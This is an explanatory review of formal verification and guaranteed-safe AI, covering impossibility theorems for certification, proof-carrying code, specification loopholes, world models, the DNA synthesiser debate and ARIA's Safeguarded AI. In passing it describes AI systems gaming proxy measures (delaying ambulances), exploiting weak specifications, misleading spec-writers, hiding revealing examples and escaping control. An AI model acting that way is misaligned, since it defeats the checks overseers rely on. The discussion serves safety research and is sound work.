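Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a certificate still holds after a system rewrites itself. In this framework, self-modification is a rule Φ that turns the code of any program into the code of its next version. Programs that behave identically must have next versions that behave identically, and Φ must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and its next version must be unsafe too. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its next version will have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to "has a next version with the same safety status", which is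 a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and which are therefore no longer general. Suppose that a program is safe if it always answers and never answers 3, and that each modification adds 2 to all of its answers. This rule meets every condition of the theorem, because it turns the safe program that always answers 1 into one that always answers 3. But a program that always answers 0 will become one that always answers 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet every version is provably safe because its answers are always even.

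The theorem depends on the assumption that the procedure must handle every program and every kind of modification. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies if designers limit the system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though the system then loses some of its ability to improve.

The paper also argues that adding supervisors does not help. A supervisor able to judge everything a general AI might do would have to be a general AI itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a serious objection to using one AI to certify another, but it does not apply to a proof checker, which never has to predict what a system will do and does not rewrite itself.

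### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that an AI system cannot have all three of the properties in their title. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". People trust it if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

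Let A be a system that judges whether programs are harmless. Assume that A always finishes and does no harm itself. Then consider this program:

```
if A(this_program) == "harmless":
    open_safe()
```

If A answers "harmless", the program opens the safe, which makes that answer false. So an accurate A never gives that answer, the safe stays closed, and the program is harmless. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can conclude this, but A itself has to answer "don't know". Training A to handle this program produces a new system, for which someone can write a new program of the same kind.

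The theorem depends on people trusting that A is accurate. Without that assumption, they cannot complete the proof either, so their advantage over A comes from an extra premise rather than better reasoning. A could print the same proof with the premise stated ("if I am accurate, this program is harmless") and still abstain from a verdict.

The first version of the paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), used "safe" for accurate and "AGI" for human-level, which made the result sound more alarming than it is. The theorem allows a proof that a system is accurate. If people had such a proof, they would have good reason to trust the system, and it would then have to abstain on some programs that they could judge. Panigrahy and Sharan note that it could still solve a vast number of other problems. They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities.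 Even if those probabilities may be off by as much as 0.25, the system must abstain on some program that stops with a probability of at least 99%.

### One program at a time

The usual reply to such arguments predates all three papers. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued from Rice's theorem that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligent AI would stay contained, because it might run any program. Researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem rules out a method for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

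The researchers added that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This is less reassuring now that AI agents routinely write and run new programs. But a computer can still be restricted to programs that come with a valid proof of safety, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. The computer then only has to check whether a particular proof is valid, which always takes a finite time, and never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. It will reject some safe programs because their proofs are missing or faulty. An adversary gains nothing from this incompleteness, because the only mistake it causes is rejecting safe programs.

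### A safe program without a proof

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a simple example of what the rule costs:

```
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
open_safe()
```

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. If the conjecture is true, the loop never ends and the safe stays closed. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) still treated the conjecture as open in December 2026. A computer that accepts only programs proven safe must therefore reject this one, even though it is very probably safe.

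Some of these rejections are temporary. Mathematicians have long known how to write a program that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is false. If such a program opened the safe when it stopped, the computer would have had to reject it in October 2026. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with Claude's help, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The program could now carry that proof.

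Others are permanent. For any checking system that never approves an unsafe program, someone can write a program that searches all possible certificates for one the system would accept as evidence of the program's own safety, and opens the safe if it finds one. The search must fail, because otherwise the system would approve a program that opens the safe. The program is therefore safe, but the system never approves it. Pérez-Acle proves that this program is only a fixed amount longer than the checking system's own code.

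The Goldbach program is easy to repair. If its last line reads "stop" instead of "open_safe()", the program is provably safe, and if the conjecture is true, it behaves exactly as the original does. A wrapper that blocks a forbidden operation can make any program safe in the same way, as long as software can recognise the operation. Some requirements can't be enforced like this. If a program must eventually answer every request, no amount of waiting proves that it has failed, because it may just be slow. A designer can substitute a different requirement, such as an answer within a minute, which a program provably meets if it returns "don't know" when time runs out.

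Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Among 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one, though the simulation left out programs it could not classify. But random programs are a poor guide to what an AI would write. The entry points that Claude could not prove free of crashes are a more realistic example, although nobody knows how many contain real bugs and how many are only hard to prove safe.

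### What each approach pays

These theorems also apply to interpretability. The Goldbach program is four lines long, and a reader can understand its mechanism completely without knowing whether it is safe. A complete explanation of a network could leave the same kind of question open. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can read all of the code and still faces the barrier, because the question itself is difficult. Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for confirming that two arbitrary programs behave identically, so nobody can expect a universal test of whether an extracted program matches its source.

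For a fixed network on a real computer, the question is decidable in principle, and the main difficulty is the time needed to decide it. Even if each program may run for only T steps, a checker that is always right must spend close to T steps on some programs. In the worst case, the checker can do little better than run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. A faster checker must sometimes abstain or make mistakes.

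Proof-carrying code excludes some safe programs, but this matters less when developers can choose what to write. Linux kernel developers already accept this tradeoff for small extension programs, since the kernel's verifier rejects any that it cannot prove safe.

Certification is most burdensome for systems that keep learning afterward, because each update can invalidate the certificate. A developer could require each update to come with a proof that the new version is safe and will apply the same rule to its own updates. If the first version is safe, every later one is too, and none of the theorems rules this out. But the system has to wait while each proof is checked, and Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system that does not wait will act for a time without a certificate. For a large neural network, the requirement is currently impossible to meet, because nobody can prove that even the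 original version is safe.

A more practical approach is to let the network learn inside a fixed, verified program. A proof that no payment exceeds a set limit then stays valid however the network changes, as long as the network cannot alter the program that enforces the limit. The proof checker must also stay fixed. Before replacing it, an AI system would have to prove that the new checker never accepts a false statement. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency, so if the new checker's logic is the same as the old one's or stronger, people would have to approve it on other grounds.

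## Can real-world safety be written as a formal specification?

A proof checker can verify that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people want. Tegmark and Omohundro planned for people to write the specifications and expected the code and proofs to be the hard part. AI has since become good at writing both. But nobody knows how to write specifications for some of the dangers that worry provable-safety advocates most.

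### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and receives this one in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The "ensures" line requires that no number in the result comes before a smaller one. The program ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so Dafny correctly accepts the program.

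One could also require the result to be as long as the input, but then a program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. Requiring the same numbers to appear in both lists rules that out, but a program could still turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2. The missing condition is that each number must appear equally often in both lists:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how many times each item occurs. For any list of whole numbers, exactly one result now meets both conditions, so an untrusted author cannot choose the output. The author could still write a program that takes a century to finish, because neither condition limits running time.

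Sorting is easy to specify because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, but there is no such agreement about "cause no harm". If the specification for a medical AI system requires only that no treatment it recommends ever harms a patient, the system can comply by never recommending any treatment, just as a sorting program can comply with a rule that its output be in order by always returning an empty list. If the system must also treat the sick, someone has to decide which side effects are acceptable, for whom and at what odds. Nobody has a complete list of such conditions, or a way to recognise when a list is complete.

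Dalrymple and colleagues, whose 2024 position paper is the most detailed plan for guarantees about the real world, acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it, among many other things, so formalizing the rule would require a very detailed description of the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs, which interpretability cannot yet provide.

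A measurable substitute for harm is easier to define, but it may stop working once a system aims at it. Suppose an AI that controls a city's traffic must limit the number of injured people arriving at hospitals, which is normally a reasonable measure of road safety. A system that searches widely for ways to stay below the limit might do so by delaying ambulances. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this problem with Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They conclude that a specification may need to be very accurate if the system is good at planning.

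### World model, specification and verifier

A proof about a program alone can only relate its outputs to its inputs. Most safety properties concern what happens afterwards, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework with three parts, which they call guaranteed safe AI:

- a world model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which of those effects are acceptable;
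- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A hot-water tank is simple enough to show all three. The specification is that the water never exceeds 50 °C. In the world model, the water starts at 48 °C or less, warms by 1 to 3 degrees a minute when the heater is on, and never warms when it is off. Once a minute, a controller reads the temperature and switches the heater on only if the reading is 45 °C or less. The proof has two cases. If the heater is on, the water reaches at most 45 + 3 = 48 °C before the next reading. If it is off, the water gets no warmer. So the water never exceeds 48 °C, which meets the specification.

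Now suppose someone installs a stronger heater, which warms the water by 6 degrees a minute. The water can then go from 45 to 51 °C between readings. The proof is still valid, but the world model no longer describes this tank. The specification can also be wrong while the world model is right. If the sensor is at the bottom of the tank and people draw water from the top, where it is hotter, a proof about the sensor's reading doesn't protect anyone from scalding.

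Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the probability that the system really meets the specification is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per second and ε equal to one in a million, this gives at least 92% for a day and 55% for a week. For a year the guarantee is practically worthless. This is one reason to verify a system only for a short period, and then to shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again.

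Even this calculation may be too optimistic for a powerful AI, since it requires a trustworthy value for ε. A failure rate measured for the model in ordinary use may not hold, because a system that searches for plans the verifier will accept could favour the situations where the model is wrong, for the same reason that the traffic controller found the ambulances.

### Two readings of the DNA example

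DNA synthesisers, which make strands of DNA to order, are the most disputed example in this debate. Laboratories use them for ordinary research, but a terrorist might try to use one to make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that, with provably safe infrastructure, these machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". The requirements for such a proof depend on what "safety" means.

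It could mean that the machine never makes a sequence on a given list. For every order s, the specification is then

the machine makes s ⇒ no entry on the list occurs in s

DNA sequences are written in a four-letter alphabet, so checking a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences is as precise as searching a document for a word. An engineer could write a program that does this check, prove that it never misses a match, and build a synthesiser that makes only the orders the program approves. Dalrymple and colleagues include building synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the tasks that need no complex specification. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

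Omohundro has since explained that he and Tegmark had a list of permitted sequences in mind, which a biosafety board might draw up. This is just as easy to specify:

the machine makes s ⇒ s is on the list

A list of permitted sequences is also safer, because the machine refuses anything unfamiliar. But a researcher with a harmless new sequence has to wait for approval, and the board has to judge what is safe without a proof. Omohundro's explanation makes good sense for the machine itself. However, the 2023 paper also promised that AI used for biochemical design would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and a list of permitted sequences cannot establish that.

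"Safety" could also mean that the machine never makes anything dangerous to people. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example close to this, in which an AI uses a world model of how molecular structures relate to disease to verify that the risk of harmful uses of each sequence stays below a cautious limit. Nobody has such a model. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal for DNA synthesisers "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and pointed out that scientists cannot yet account for all the genetic material in the human body.

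In a 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, replied to Dickson and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that a guarantee does not require a precise prediction. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, it is enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. Researchers could model each viral protein next to each human cell-surface protein in a tiny patch of membrane. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 kinds of surface protein, that means 30,000 small calculations rather than a simulation of the whole body. The test would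 also reject some useful sequences, such as certain gene therapies.

This is a much better target than simulating a body, and it shows how a stricter but clearer requirement can replace a vague one. But something that cannot enter human cells could still be dangerous to people. The position paper's specification also covers toxic substances, for example, which need a different test. Each of the 30,000 calculations would also have to be right whenever it clears a protein, which depends on biology that researchers only partly understand. Ammann acknowledges that the full defence system built on this idea, which would include a database of antibodies against possible threats, is beyond current capabilities.

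### Incomplete science and unknown starting conditions

Dickson also objects more broadly that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain design errors, but did not prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. Dickson expects guarantees about AI to be similarly limited, covering at best rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

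Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, and every branch of engineering has simplified models that work. Engineers also choose designs that fit their models. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that keep a chip's behaviour predictable, just as a programmer can write code that is easy to verify. This is a good answer for chips, tanks and power stations, but a poor one for immune systems and elections, which nobody designed to be predictable.

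Even with complete laws of physics, a prediction needs data about the initial state. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. Dickson thinks the problem deserves more attention. Mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and the map still contained errors that people had to correct by hand.

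Ammann answers that only exact predictions need exact data. The proof about the tank assumed only that the water started at 48 °C or below and that the heater warmed it by 1 to 3 degrees a minute. Computer scientists call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps some things that can't. A specification that holds for everything the model allows therefore also holds in reality.

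Keeping the model cautious without making it useless is difficult. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow quickly. If a one-centimetre uncertainty in an object's position doubles every hour, it grows to about 168 kilometres in a day. A model that allows for this is still sound, but hardly any useful plan would pass the check. Ammann accepts that the approach works best where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate.

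Human behaviour is a problem for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both readable and very accurate, and suggest allowing for a range of behaviour instead. A model for a self-driving car might assume that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to three metres per second. A car that avoids every path the model allows will also avoid the one the pedestrian takes, unless the pedestrian runs faster than that. But on a crowded street, such a car might never move.

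Ammann does not consider the approach promising for problems that depend on what individual people do, or for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Someone might do almost anything after reading a chatbot's answer. Excluding these cases rules out much of what the 2023 paper promised. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons", and they warned that it might manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. "Never escapes" can be written as a precise rule about which signals may leave a computer. The promises about lying and bioweapons depend on what people believe or on what a design does in a human body.

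### Has the work only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the framework only moves the problem "around a bit". Instead of arguing directly that the AI is safe, the developer has to argue that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked directly on which dangers to expect and why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

Moving the work from understanding the AI to modelling the world is worthwhile if it leaves less work to do. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable world model may be easier to obtain than a readable AI, just as the rules of chess, which fit on a few pages, are easier to check than a program that plays well. Engineers can also reuse a model of a power grid for every new AI system that controls it. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is much stronger when the AI deals with people because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, an accurate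 model of human behaviour would itself be a form of AGI.

Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how much advocates promise. Dickson says advocates claim they can guarantee failure rates of zero, and that rough estimates would be a much more reasonable aim. Ammann calls this a false choice, because one can also prove an upper limit on a probability, such as a chance of at most 1% that a part overheats. Dickson's description fits the absolute language of the 2023 paper better than it fits the position paper, which explicitly allows such limits. A proven limit is more rigorous than an estimate from testing, but the proof can only derive it from other probabilities in the world model, which ultimately come from measurements.

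Ammann would add safeguards outside the proof. A monitor can compare the real system with the world model and hand control to a simpler backup if the two don't match. If the monitor reads the tank's temperature every ten seconds, it will detect that the stronger heater adds one degree in that time, twice what the model allows. It can then switch the heater off at about 46 °C. In more complex systems, the verifier may only have to show that the backup could still recover over the next few steps, which is easier than proving that the advanced system is always safe. This works when the backup can still bring the system to a safe state, but it couldn't reverse harm such as the spread of a virus.

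### Starting with narrow properties

Tegmark and Omohundro recommend working on simpler properties, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, before worrying about how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". They also want to secure cryptocurrencies, private messages and critical infrastructure. Ammann expects the approach to first matter strategically in infrastructure, since secure power grids and water systems would limit the damage a hostile person or AI could do.

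This is the most convincing of the replies because it does not depend on a definition of harm. A guarantee that an attacker cannot take over a pumping station is valuable whatever the attacker wants. But even a narrow specification can omit something important. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. During that time, a proof that no missile could launch without the code would have been correct but would have offered little protection.

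Narrow properties are also far from enough to certify a general AI. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, which is plausible for machines and software. But that coverage would not extend to an AI that uses every secure system as intended, with valid credentials, and gives its users bad advice.

### Letting AI write the specification

If specifications are now the bottleneck, developers will want AI to write those too. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is checking these specifications, because only the user can say whether they are right. There is no equivalent of a proof checker that can reject a bad specification.

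*Re:Form* (2025) describes a small language model trained to write Dafny programs with specifications, and examines 115 of the model's failures by comparing its specifications with reference versions. In 60 cases the specification was too weak, in 51 it could not be verified, and in 4 it was trivial. The weak specifications are the most dangerous, because the program often passed verification and only the comparison exposed the gap. New software usually has no reference specification to compare with.

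Other kinds of error are easier to notice. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) classifies 1,652 errors that language models made with VeriFast, a verification tool. About 23% were syntax or type errors that stop the file from compiling. Another 71% were practical errors, such as missing hints that the tool needs to find a proof. Only 6% were theoretical errors, and few specifications contained contradictions that would let any program pass.

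An AI that sees a program while writing the specification may copy the program's mistakes. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders over £100, but its program also gives the discount on orders of exactly £100. If the AI writes "at least £100" in the specification, the faulty program passes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this with programs that did not meet their written requirements. Only about a quarter of them received a specification that was both valid and consistent with the requirement. It was less common for a faulty program to pass verification. When one did, it was more often because the program had misled the AI than because the specification was too weak.

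Tests can expose many weak specifications. When one piece of Dafny code calls another, the verifier uses only the specification of the called code, not its implementation. Suppose a test calls the sorting program on 3, 1, 2 and asserts that the result is 1, 2, 3. With the first specification, Dafny cannot prove the assertion, because that specification also allows an empty list. The test exposes the missing condition even if the program sorts perfectly.

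*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) applied this idea to 110 Dafny programs, using AI models to write the specifications and proof hints. Weak or incomplete requirements on the result consistently made tests fail, even when the program had passed verification. A few other mistakes, such as overly strict requirements, were easier to catch by adding statements that ought to fail. The models eventually succeeded on 108 of the 110 programs, but the programs were only moderately complex and had known correct answers. Tests also can only include cases that someone has thought of.

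Software can also search for common tricks, as it does in vericoding. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes checks for specifications that place no requirement on the result or only a trivially true one, along with a language model that looks for other kinds of cheating. Such checks would catch a specification with no "ensures" line, but they might well miss the specification that allowed an empty list, because its requirement that the result be in order is not trivially true.

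A better use of AI may be to find revealing examples for people to judge. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it look for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. Someone who doubts that the "multiset" line is necessary can see that, without it, the specification allows a program to turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2. An example like this is easier to judge than a formula. The method is less reliable if the AI is hostile, because it could leave out the example that matters. If the same model writes the specification, the program and the tests, a misunderstanding can appear in all three and go unnoticed.

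As proofs become easier to produce, confidence in verified software therefore increasingly depends on the part that no machine can check. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme plan from May 2026, likewise argues that as verification scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit these carefully.

### What Safeguarded AI has changed

That plan belongs to a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple (2023) set out the original ambition in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. He expected that people would eventually build models that humans could inspect and that would "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends. The programme that followed, Safeguarded AI, was meant to show that powerful AI could work in safety-critical fields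 under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple also hoped to build a consensus that such AI should act only through a gatekeeper that first verifies its outputs.

ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI models, and moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for modelling and verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than expected, so funding specialised ones was no longer worthwhile. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

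Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. The core of its specification could be quite simple, such as a rule that no message gets through without a valid signature. The firewall would keep intruders out, but it would not show that an authorised operator's command is wise.

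ARIA's first target is now a field where people can state many useful properties precisely, though ARIA does not give the difficulty of specifying safety as a reason for the change. The May 2026 plan keeps broader ambitions, including energy systems, medical devices and climate models. It also funds tools for writing and auditing specifications, and research on how groups with different preferences can agree on acceptable risks.

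Safeguarded AI's plan mostly describes tools the programme intends to build before it ends in late 2027. Its evidence that verified systems withstand real attacks comes from an earlier American programme, in which components such as seL4 resisted professional attackers, including on a helicopter. Safeguarded AI has changed what its researchers are trying to verify, but the plan reports no verified system of its own that would settle the dispute with Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds.

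### What extracted code changes

Program extraction produces a program but not its specification. Michaud and colleagues could verify the adder they extracted because Dafny already had a definition of addition. If researchers extracted a program from a network that recommends drug doses, they could prove that it never recommends more than a maximum dose, as with the insulin pump. To prove that the dose will not harm a particular patient, they would still need the model of the human body, which the readable code would not supply.

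Dalrymple and colleagues present extraction as an alternative to their framework, because researchers could prove properties of the extracted program directly, without a separate world model. This may be easier when researchers can't build a good world model, but it limits the proofs to properties of the program's outputs. Even proving that an extracted chess program makes only legal moves requires writing down the rules of chess, which are a small world model. A similar proof for a program that runs a power grid would require a description of the grid.

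Extraction could help with the specification in two ways. First, people can read the extracted code and may notice a loophole in the specification. Anyone who reads the sorting program that always returns an empty list will see that the specification lacks a condition. Second, extraction could supply part of a world model. If a network had learned to predict the temperature of a water tank, researchers might turn it into a formula, then check the formula against measurements and add a margin for error. They would still need the measurements because a formula that matches the network perfectly also reproduces its mistakes.

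For the same reason, developers should not derive the specification from the extracted code. Suppose the shop's discount applies only to orders above £100, but the network has learned to give it on orders of exactly £100 as well. Faithfully extracted code will contain the same error. An AI that writes a specification from that code may permit the error, and the proof will then succeed. The rule that the discount applies only above £100 has to come from the shop.
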